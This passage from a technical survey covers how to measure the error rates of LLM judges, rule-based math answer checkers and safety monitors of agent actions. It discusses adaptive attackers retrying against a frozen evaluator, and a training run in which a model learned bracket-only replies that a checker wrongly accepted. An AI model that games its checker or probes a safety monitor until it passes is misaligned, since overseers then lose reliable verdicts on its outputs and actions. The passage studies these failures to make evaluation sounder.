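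How a team chooses its sample affects the result as much as the evaluator does. Crayton also tested the same evaluator on 550 responses, deliberately including many difficult ones, and F1 fell to 0.669. A sample like that is useful for finding failures, but its error rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. Weng and colleagues needed enough ambiguous cases to study, so they made half of one sample ambiguous, although such cases were only about 10% of the collection. A team needs to reweight either kind of sample before quoting an overall rate from it.

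Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If $c$ is the true share of acceptable items, the evaluator's pass share is too high by

$$(1-c)\,\text{FAR} - c\,\text{FRR}.$$

The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled out, so the measured rate was off by only 4 percentage points. That is adequate for estimating a rate, but it would not be adequate for deciding which individual items to block, where all 24 mistakes count.

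### Conditional accuracy profiles

Li and colleagues propose replacing the single accuracy with a profile. They study judges that choose the better of two responses, and define the accuracy of judge $j$ under condition $c$ as

$$\text{CAP}_c(j;\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\big[\mathbb{I}_c(x;j)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the part of the test set that belongs to the condition and $\mathbb{I}_c$ is 1 if the judge meets the condition's requirement on item $x$ and 0 otherwise. Four of the eight conditions cover kinds of error in the worse response: a fabricated fact, reversed logic, an overclaim, or an omitted qualification. Three cover changes that shouldn't matter, namely polished style, padded length and the order of the two responses. The last asks whether the judge's stated reasons support a correct verdict.

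When a change shouldn't affect the verdict, the judge scores a point only if it is right both before and after the change, so a judge that is consistently wrong gets no points.

On the 139 hard items that Li and colleagues built independently of the judges' mistakes, overall accuracy and accuracy on omissions ranked the judges very differently:

| Judge | Overall | Omissions (30 items) | 95% interval for omissions |
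|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 36.7% | 23–52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 56.7% | 42–72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 51.7% | 38–65% |

Li and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy does not predict sensitivity to omissions. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that the best judge overall did no better than guessing on omissions. Guessing between two responses gives 50%, and the intervals for Llama and GPT-4o-mini both include 50%, so neither result is clear evidence that the judge noticed omissions at all. GPT-4o-mini was also near 50% overall. The omission results matter to users who care about missing caveats in legal or medical text.

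An evaluator's accuracy profile depends on how the test was built. When a different model wrote the flawed responses, the judges' accuracy fell by up to 40 points, although their ranking mostly held. The same method would suit evaluators that pass or fail single items. Each regime would be a condition, with separate error rates for passing bad items and failing good ones.

### What a small test can show

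Dividing a test set into regimes leaves fewer items in each, and the error rates become less certain. Suppose an evaluator makes no false accepts on 58 dangerous actions. If its true false-accept rate were $f$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-f)^{58}$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^{58} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/58} \approx 5.0\%.$$

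An evaluator that makes no errors on 58 cases could still have a true error rate of about one in twenty. After $n$ cases without an error, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$. To show that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator must judge 299 dangerous actions without an error, and harmless actions in the same test don't count towards that number.

When there are some errors, a confidence interval gives the range of true error rates that fit the data reasonably well. The 95% interval is 0.5% to 13.5% for Crayton's 1 wrongly flagged response in 38, and 17% to 55% for the 7 in 21. Crayton estimates that reliably detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two kinds of prompt would take about 292 acceptable responses for each kind.

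These calculations assume that the items are independent. Six models' answers to the same question are not independent, because a confusing question may cause the evaluator to misjudge all six. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by drawing whole questions at random, with replacement, and recalculating the error rate. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. If the claim is about new attack types, the bootstrap should draw whole attack types instead, but no method can give a useful interval from only three of them.

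### Comparing two evaluators on the same items

Two evaluators should score the same items, so that neither gets an easier set. The comparison then depends only on the items where exactly one of them is right. Suppose evaluators A and B each judge 100 items:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 70 | 15 |
| **A wrong** | 5 | 10 |

A is 85% accurate and B is 75%. The 80 items on which both were right or both were wrong don't show which is better. If the two were equally accurate, each of the other 20 items would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. The observed split is therefore some evidence that A is better. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. A test that treated the results as two separate samples of 100 would give a p-value of about 0.075, which is weaker evidence.

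A team comparing two evaluators should run the test separately on items that deserve to pass and items that deserve to fail. Otherwise one evaluator might appear more accurate because it rejects fewer good items, even though it accepts more dangerous ones.

Pairing also helps show whether an apparent effect comes from an evaluator's errors. Crayton compared a neutral follow-up prompt with one that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, on 300 matched cases. The confident prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the hybrid evaluator, but by 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, according to the reference model's labels. The evaluator overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), so most of the apparent effect came from scoring errors.

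### Correcting a score for known errors

A team that knows an evaluator's error rates can correct the overall score. The standard method comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose an evaluator flags outputs as unsafe. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, which is 1 minus the false-accept rate. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of safe outputs that it leaves alone, which is 1 minus the false-reject rate. If $\pi$ is the true share of unsafe outputs, the earlier formula for the pass share, rewritten for the share $p$ of flagged outputs, becomes

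$$p = \text{Se}\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi) = (1-\text{Sp}) + \pi\,(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}.$$

If an evaluator with a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 20% of outputs, the true rate is 0.15 / 0.85 = 17.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to the share of correct answers, so sensitivity there means the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

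The denominator, $J = \text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1$, is called Youden's index. It equals 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that performs at chance, as happens with identical surface twins. When $J = 0$, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from labelled items, which adds uncertainty. With $n$ unlabelled outputs, $m_1$ labelled unsafe ones and $m_0$ labelled safe ones, the variance that Lee and colleagues give is, in the notation used here,

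$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right].$$

Running the evaluator on more outputs reduces only the first term. In the example above, with unlimited outputs but 50 labelled items of each kind, the corrected rate is 17.6% plus or minus about 6 points. Over 90% of that variance comes from the estimate of specificity, because most outputs are safe and a small error in specificity affects all of the safe ones. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the labelling between safe and unsafe outputs. In this example, their approximation gives nearly three times as many labelled safe outputs as unsafe ones.

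With very few labels, the correction can give impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from only three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is lower than $1-\text{Sp}$. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, estimated sensitivity from 70 labelled pairs and specificity from 94, and set any negative estimate to zero. It also states the assumption the method depends on, that the judge's error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

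That assumption is the one most likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a team measured a sensitivity of 0.90 on familiar attacks, but the sensitivity on a new kind of attack is 0.60. If the evaluator still flags 20% of outputs and specificity is unchanged, the true unsafe rate is 0.15 / 0.55 = 27.3%. The team would report 17.6%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 20%.

### Prediction-powered inference

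Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator scores a large set of outputs, people label a random sample from the same source, and the difference between the labels and the evaluator's verdicts on that sample corrects the overall score:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}}\big).$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share of labelled outputs that people passed, $\hat{p}_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share of them that the evaluator passed, and $\hat{p}_{\text{all}}$ is the share of the large set that the evaluator passed. In the original version $\lambda$ is 1. Suppose people pass 80% of 200 outputs, and the evaluator passes 74% of the same 200 and 73% of 10,000 others. The estimate is 80% + (73% − 74%) = 79%. The evaluator's pass rate is one percentage point higher on the labelled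 sample than on the rest, so the method lowers the human pass rate by one point.

A random sample has the same expected pass share as the full set, so the bracket averages zero and any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased. A later version, PPI++, sets $\lambda$ to minimise the variance. If the evaluator's verdicts are nearly useless, $\lambda$ approaches zero and the method relies on the human labels alone, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches and, according to Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), found that PPI++ gives more precise estimates for pass/fail verdicts.

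If only the share of unsafe outputs changes between the labelled data and the new data, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works but prediction-powered inference doesn't. For example, if half of the labelled outputs were unsafe, the evaluator with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 would flag 47.5% of the labelled outputs, so the original version of prediction-powered inference would add 2.5 points to the flagged share. On new data where the evaluator flags 20%, the estimate would be 22.5%, but the true rate would be 17.6%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. But if sensitivity or specificity changes, both methods can fail, and the safe remedy for either is to label a random sample from the new regime.

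Fiedler shows how badly old labels can mislead. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
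| Rogan–Gladen, one model's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers ($J$ = 0.38) than Gemma's ($J$ = 0.09). When both models share one set of error rates, the correction divides the raw difference by $J$. This can enlarge a difference that has the wrong sign but cannot reverse it. For example, −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. PPI++ gave the correct sign but overestimated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

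Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero before sharing labels between them, but this check isn't enough. On mathematics questions, the two values of $J$ were statistically compatible and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Human labels may also give a more precise estimate without a judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. They found that none was accurate enough for a corrected score to have lower variance than an estimate from the human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

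### Opponents who keep trying

All of these methods estimate an average over some fixed source of inputs. An adaptive attacker is not such a source. The earlier example, in which 100 tries against a 1% false-accept rate gave a 63% chance of success, is one case of a general formula for $k$ independent attempts at a false-accept rate of $f$:

$$S(k) = 1-(1-f)^k.$$

Real errors are rarely independent, and their pattern can matter more than their average. Suppose evaluator A wrongly accepts 1% of attempts, at random. Evaluator B wrongly accepts every attempt at 5% of forbidden tasks and no attempts at the others. The attacker's chance of success on a randomly chosen task is then:

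| Attempts allowed | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 5.0% |

A is safer if the attacker gets one attempt, but B is safer if the attacker gets six or more. Each evaluator's accuracy against attackers depends on the number of attempts allowed, so a reported result has to include that number. It should also include what the attacker could see, such as the verdict, a numerical score or the evaluator's code, since more information makes each attempt more effective.

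A fixed adversarial test set cannot provide this curve. Li and colleagues compared seven judges on JudgeBench and on JudgeBench-Pro, a version with 1,178 pairs designed to trigger judges' biases. Averaged over three conditions, accuracy fell by 47.0 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 10.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is good evidence that Haiku was more vulnerable to those particular tricks. But nobody adapted the pairs to Gemini's verdicts during the test, so its accuracy may drop further against an attacker who does.

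A more informative test is to give a search program, or a team of people, a stated number of attempts against the frozen evaluator and report how often they succeed after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts. If 10,000 independent attempts by one method all fail, the $3/n$ approximation puts that method's success rate below about 0.03% per attempt, but it gives no bound for methods that nobody tried.

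## Labelled tests of answer checkers in mathematics and science

Mathematics is the easiest field for comparing rules with LLM judges, because most questions have a reference answer and people seldom disagree about whether a reply matches it. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four datasets that developers use for reinforcement learning: MATH, DeepscaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. They collected 8,000 replies from models that write short solutions and models that reason at length before answering. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and two people checked a sample of its labels. They agreed with GPT-4o slightly less on Skywork-OR1 (a kappa of 0.91) than on the other three datasets (0.94 to 0.96). Because they used the same written instructions as GPT-4o, high agreement would not reveal a fault in the instructions.

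### Correct answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers. One is a string matcher from the training library VERL. The other two, the Qwen-Math checker and Hugging Face's Math-Verify, interpret LaTeX. The table gives each checker's recall on replies from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model. The last column is for WebInstruct-Verified, whose questions cover physics, finance and other subjects.

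| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision was at least 99% on every mathematics dataset and at least 98% on science, so a reply that passed was almost certainly correct. The paper's headline average recall of 86% in mathematics matches that of the string matcher alone, while the two checkers that parse formulas average 92% and 93%. Parsing helped on every dataset, but even the best checker rejected 42% of the correct science answers. Math-Verify did best on Skywork-OR1 but was 11 points behind Qwen-Math on science, so a developer could not have chosen the best science checker from the mathematics results.

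The rejected answers are often unremarkable. These examples come from Huang and colleagues, from Cai and colleagues, and from *TinyV* (2025), which classifies correct answers that rules reject:

| Reference answer | Correct reply that a rule rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $C_n^4$ | $\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$ | Huang and colleagues |
| $\frac{\pi}{4}$ | 45° | Huang and colleagues |
| $\frac{448}{15625}$ | 0.028672 | Cai and colleagues |
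| $(-\infty,-3)\cup(3,+\infty)$ | $(-\infty,-3)\cup(3,\infty)$ | *TinyV* |

In the first pair, $C_n^4$ means the number of ways to choose four things from $n$, and the reply writes that number out. A parser without this convention might read $C_n^4$ as a variable raised to the fourth power. In the second pair, the checker has to use the question to identify the answer as an angle, and treat 45 degrees as equal to $\pi/4$ radians. The third reply differs only in writing a fraction as a decimal, and the fourth only in an optional plus sign. Parsers also have trouble with multi-part answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that Math-Verify handled simple formatting differences but had difficulty with disjoint ranges and with questions that have several valid tuples.

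Recall also depends on how developers configure a checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit by Xin that gave four configurations of widely used checkers the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers, and two configurations of one library disagreed on about half of them. Skywork's developers also had to wrap each reference answer in a LaTeX box before parsing it, because parsing the bare answer could change the expression (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, 2025).

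Rule-based checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Xin found that one checker accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, probably because it tolerates a small relative error. That tolerance might be reasonable for a physical measurement but is wrong for a count. The Skywork developers, who combined the checkers' verdicts with human judgments, also report that two rule-based checkers, including VERL's version of the original MATH checker, made more errors of both kinds. So the near-perfect precision in Huang and colleagues' test may not hold for other sets of replies.

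### Why recall falls as models improve

Huang and colleagues also tested Math-Verify on answers from different models. Its recall averaged 92% on answers from the two long-reasoning models, lower than on answers from the weaker models. They explain that only advanced models solve the most complex questions, whose answers rule-based checkers often misjudge.

Recall counts only correct replies, so a question affects recall only when a model solves it. Suppose a test has 80 questions with simple numerical answers and 20 whose answers are long expressions, and a rule accepts 98% of correct replies to the first group and 60% to the second.

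| | Simple answers solved | Long expressions solved | Rule's recall | True score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 70 | 2 | 96.9% | 72 | 69.8 |
| Stronger model | 78 | 14 | 92.2% | 92 | 84.8 |

Both rows use the same rule and questions, but the mix of correct answers now includes more forms that the rule's writers did not foresee. The rule also understates the stronger model's lead, which it measures as 15 points instead of 20.

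Recall fell from 95% on MATH to 88% on Skywork-OR1 with the same checker and answering model, which supports this explanation. The comparison between models is less clear because reasoning models may also write simple answers in unusual ways. Comparing recall only on questions that every model solved would separate the two causes. If the drop disappeared, harder questions would explain it. Otherwise, writing style would be at least partly responsible.

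### LLM judges on the same replies

Huang and colleagues' main table of results for LLM judges is easy to misread because it covers only the hard cases, the replies that Math-Verify had already rejected. Random guessing had an average precision of 17% on these replies, so roughly one in six was actually correct.

An appendix gives results for the same judges on all the replies from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Averaging the four mathematics datasets gives this comparison:

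| Checker | Precision, rejected replies | Recall, rejected replies | Precision, all replies | Recall, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rule) | – | 0% by selection | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 51% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79% | 59% | 98.4% | 92.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 99.3% | 95.2% |
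| general-verifier (1.5B) | 90% | 86% | 99.1% | 97.2% |

The 7B DeepSeek judge has a precision of 98.4% on all replies and 79% on the rejected ones. The rejected replies were harder, and few of them deserved to pass, which usually lowers precision. Only the 98.4% figure describes the judge working alone.

Across all replies, the two 7B judges had slightly lower recall than Math-Verify. The DeepSeek judge recovered 59% of the correct answers that Math-Verify rejected, or about 4 in every 100 correct answers, but rejected about 5 in every 100 that Math-Verify accepted. Huang and colleagues attribute such errors to small models overthinking straightforward cases. They combine the rule and the judge with a rescue gate because the two make different mistakes.

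Checkers with similarly high precision can also differ in how often they accept wrong replies. On Skywork-OR1, precision was 98.8% for the rule-based Math-Verify and 96.7% for the 7B DeepSeek judge, with nearly equal recall. If 60% of the replies were correct, those figures imply that Math-Verify accepted 1.6% of the wrong replies and the judge 4.5%, nearly three times as many.

The last two models in the table, which their developers trained specifically to check answers, had higher recall than the rule. Their advantage is harder to interpret because they were also given the question, whereas the untrained judges received only the reference answer and the reply. In addition, xVerify learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, according to *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and GPT-4o also supplied the labels in this test, so xVerify's score may partly measure its agreement with GPT-4o.

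Cai and colleagues found a far less accurate LLM judge when they tested checkers on replies to 500 MATH questions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model. Their rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 replies and accepted no wrong ones. The LLM judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, so it was right about half the time. They report the wrong accepts as 33.6% of all 500 replies, but the false-accept rate, the share of wrong replies accepted, must be higher. At least 81 replies were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of those. In one case, the judge accepted a reply that copied out the problem with different signs and left the answer boxes empty.

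The gap between this judge and Huang and colleagues' judges could come from the model, the prompt or the replies. Base models often produce malformed text, and a judge that is accurate on tidy final answers may be much less accurate on fragments.

### Equations, sets and matrices

In many technical subjects, the answer is an equation, a set or a matrix. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that Math-Verify could reject such an answer when it was correct, only because its symbols were in a different order. In one example, the reference was $-4n\mathrm{i}$ and the reply was $-4in$, which a person would recognise as the same imaginary number.

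To choose a checker for their benchmark, they built a smaller test called Principia VerifyBench:

1. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B answered questions from the benchmark.
2. Math-Verify and an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, compared each answer with the reference.
3. The researchers drew 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted.
4. Two of eight annotators independently labelled each answer as equivalent to the reference or not, or said that they did not know.
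5. The researchers kept the 168 answers on which the two annotators gave the same verdict. Of these, 75 were equivalent to the reference and 93 were not.

The paper mentions 13 model-based checkers and lists results for nine, including these:

| Checker | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rule) | 6.0% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 88.7% | 93.8% | 80.0% |
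| CompassVerifier-32B | 91.7% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.5% | 92.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 97.2% | 92.0% |
| o3 | 94.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The 6% for Math-Verify covers only cases on which it and o3 disagreed, so it does not measure accuracy on ordinary answers. Exactly one of the two was right in each case, so their two agreement figures must add up to 100%. If they disagreed on 5% of all answers and were right whenever they agreed, Math-Verify would be about 95.3% accurate overall. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the test was adversarial towards Math-Verify. They conclude that o3 is more likely to be right when the two disagree, and the data support this well.

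The selection also affects the mix of errors, because the researchers drew equal numbers from the two kinds of disagreement, however common each was. The figures imply that Math-Verify made 88 false accepts and 70 false rejects. The false accepts show that it can accept wrong answers of this type but don't measure how often it does, so they don't contradict its near-perfect precision in Huang and colleagues' test.

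The test also leaves out any mistake that the rule and o3 shared, because it excludes cases where they gave the same verdict. This could make o3 look better than it is. The best judges also differed very little, with GPT-OSS-120B right on only two more answers than o3.

### Results by type of answer

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, VerifierBench, separates its results by type of answer. The researchers collected more than 1.3 million replies from 53 models. They removed replies on which three Qwen2.5 judges agreed, then those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave a consistent verdict under several prompts. They then removed duplicates, people labelled about 5,000 of the remaining replies, and further filtering left 2,817. Like Principia VerifyBench, VerifierBench is therefore a collection of hard cases. This selection disadvantages DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen2.5 models, because their disagreements helped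 to select the replies.

The table shows two of the judges, GPT-4.1 and CompassVerifier-32B. Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier-32B to check answers. F1 here treats correct answers as the positive class.

| Type of answer | Items | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 F1 | CompassVerifier accuracy | CompassVerifier F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 891 | 89.4% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
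| True or false | 46 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Short text | 354 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 88.4% | 79.8% |
| Number | 434 | 64.1% | 31.6% | 80.9% | 74.7% |
| Formula | 343 | 68.6% | 22.9% | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Several parts | 281 | 68.3% | 44.7% | 93.6% | 89.2% |
| Sequence | 468 | 88.3% | 43.3% | 93.2% | 74.6% |

GPT-4.1's mediocre accuracy on formulas, combined with its F1, implies that it correctly accepted only about 16 formula answers. CompassVerifier's figures imply that it correctly accepted about 86 from the same set, so at least that many were correct, and GPT-4.1 accepted fewer than one in five of them. Most of GPT-4.1's mistakes on formulas were therefore false rejects, the error usually associated with rule-based evaluators. The test required an immediate verdict with no written reasoning, which probably lowered its accuracy, since showing that two long formulas are equal can take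 several steps.

Gupta and Joshi's survey concludes that model-based checkers tend to err towards accepting answers, with some exceptions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that LLM judges tend to make false accepts, because their annotators found that most of the disputed replies were wrong. GPT-4.1's results on formulas show that whether a judge errs towards accepting or rejecting can depend on the type of answer, even within one benchmark.

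VerifierBench's results include no rule-based checker, so they cannot show which answer types suit rules better than judges. Two newer benchmarks give a partial comparison. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a set of Korean college-entrance questions, compared a GPT-5 judge with a rule on questions whose answers are integers. The two agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 runs. Only the judge accepted the answer in 351 of the 483 disagreements (nearly three-quarters), yet the paper reports no systematic tendency. The comparison also omits the quarter of runs from which the rule could not extract an answer, where a rule is most likely to fail.

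In *StudyBench*, where answers include intervals and short qualitative statements, a rule accepted 739 of 6,720 answers by Qwen3-8B, and an LLM judge then accepted 1,753 of the rest. If every acceptance was correct, the rule's recall was only 29.65%, but no human labels were used to check this. If a quarter of the judge's acceptances were mistakes, the rule's recall would still be only 36%. Rules and judges agree almost completely on integers that the rule can extract, but differ widely when answers can take many forms.

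A checker's ranking can also change between benchmarks. CompassVerifier-7B was 14 points more accurate than Qwen3-14B on VerifierBench (87.5% against 73.3%) but 5 points less accurate on Principia VerifyBench. CompassVerifier-7B was trained on data from the same collection process as VerifierBench, with no overlapping items, so VerifierBench was held-out but in-distribution. Principia's answers were less familiar, and CompassVerifier-7B rejected a fifth of the correct ones. *VerifyBench* (2025), a separate benchmark covering several subjects, similarly found that specialised checkers were more accurate overall but struggled with diverse answers, while general LLMs had higher recall.

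Human labellers need rules for deciding when two answers match. Under Liu and colleagues' guidelines, an unsimplified formula is wrong if the question asked for the simplest form, even when it equals the reference. A checker that tests only equality will accept it. Liu and colleagues also excluded numerical questions with no clear tolerance. *AutoVerifier* (2026) criticises this exclusion because the equivalence of two answers can rest on unstated assumptions. Its method is meant to learn comparison rules from recurring errors and store them in a form that people can edit. Its reported accuracy averages 93.05% over four benchmarks, but this does not measure how well the learned rules handle an unfamiliar kind of answer.

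### When the answering model adapts

All these tests use replies that models had already written, but during reinforcement learning the replies drift away from the test set.

Suppose a checker accepts 0.5% of ordinary wrong answers and 50% of replies that contain only a bracket. If brackets make up 1% of the wrong replies in a test set, its false-accept rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.5\% + 0.01 \times 50\% \approx 1.0\%.$$

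Once the model learns to reply only with brackets, the rate rises from 1% to 50%, although the checker has not changed. A model in one of Huang and colleagues' training runs made a similar shift. The original 1% would have been accurate, but even a million labelled replies from the untrained model would not have predicted the final rate unless somebody examined the bracket replies separately.

Adaptation can also make false rejects less common. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a model learned to put its answers in the LaTeX box that Math-Verify expects. A fixed test set would then overstate how many correct answers the checker rejects late in training. Harder questions make false rejects more common, because an improving model begins to solve problems whose answers a rule-based checker cannot parse.

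Few studies have measured this drift directly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an LLM judge without reference answers went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the answering model grew stronger. A judge with a reference has an easier task, so its accuracy may fall less, and the survey treats a similar decline for such judges as a hypothesis. It recommends measuring both error rates on the trained model's own replies at the start and end of training.

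## Labelled tests on agent actions

An evaluator of agent actions has no reference answer and must decide whether each action is safe to run, often from little more than the action itself. Yang's June 2026 paper on the second version of AgentTrust has the most direct comparison of rules and LLM judges on this task. Yang tested the rules and five judges on all three collections introduced earlier.

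| Collection | Harmless | In between | Dangerous | Relation to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 actions | 133 | 38 | 129 | tuning set |
| 630 actions | 188 | 98 | 344 | written separately, but the rules include patches for cases they first missed |
| 189 actions | 58 | 44 | 87 | assembled independently of the rules |

Harmless actions are labelled "allow" and dangerous ones "block". In the first two collections, everything in between is labelled "warn". The counts for the 189 were worked out from the published error rates, which fit only this split.

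The judges were three of Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek, which Yang included as a deliberately weak baseline. An evaluator scored a point only if its verdict matched the label exactly.

| Evaluator | 300 (tuning) | 630 (familiar) | 189 (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 94.7% | 95.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.7% | 84.1% |
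| GPT-5.5 | 85.7% | 76.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.3% | 80.0% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek | 85.0% | 87.1% | 69.8% |

Every judge beat the rules on the unfamiliar collection, but none did on either familiar one. In the paper's text, four judges score between 83.6% and 85.2%, but in its table only three do, and Haiku scores about eight points lower.

The three most accurate judges are too close to rank. Opus gave the exact verdict on 161 of the 189 actions, Sonnet on 159 and GPT-5.5 on 158. Even if Opus was right on every action that GPT-5.5 got right, plus three more, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. The rules got 91 right, which is too far below Opus to be due to chance, however the two sets of errors overlap.

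### Flagged and missed actions

The two error rates show more than the exact verdicts do. A warning counts as a flag on a harmless action and as a miss on a dangerous one. On the unfamiliar actions, the counts were:

| Evaluator | Harmless actions flagged (of 58) | Dangerous actions missed (of 87) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13 (22.4%) | 46 (52.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 (1.7%) | 4 (4.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 (0.0%) | 2 (2.3%) |
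| GPT-5.5 | 4 (6.9%) | 1 (1.1%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 (0.0%) | 10 (11.5%) |
| DeepSeek | 18 (31.0%) | 5 (5.7%) |

The rules flagged a harmless action or missed a dangerous one 59 times, and Sonnet did so twice. The strong judges lost most of their points to other kinds of error. Opus gave the wrong verdict on 28 actions, but only five of those were harmless actions flagged or dangerous ones missed. In the other 23 cases, it either disagreed with the label on an in-between action or sent a dangerous action to a person instead of blocking it.

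On familiar actions, the same distinction reduces the rules' lead over Sonnet from almost six points on exact verdicts to less than one. Of the 630 actions, 532 are clearly harmless or clearly dangerous. The rules wrongly flagged or missed 25 of these (95.3% accuracy) and Sonnet 29 (94.5%). On the 300 tuning actions, Opus made 10 such errors and the rules made 11.

Much of the rules' advantage on familiar actions therefore comes from matching Yang's labels on when to warn. The labelling instructions for the 300 actions, given in Yang's May paper, raise the risk level if an action cannot be undone, reaches beyond the project's own files, or touches one of several listed types of credential file. Low risk then becomes "allow", medium "warn" and high "block". A rule can apply much of this directly, especially the list of files. The judge prompt in the same paper lists five kinds of risk but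 does not define the boundary between "warn" and "block". If the June judges also worked without that definition, they lost points for placing that boundary elsewhere.

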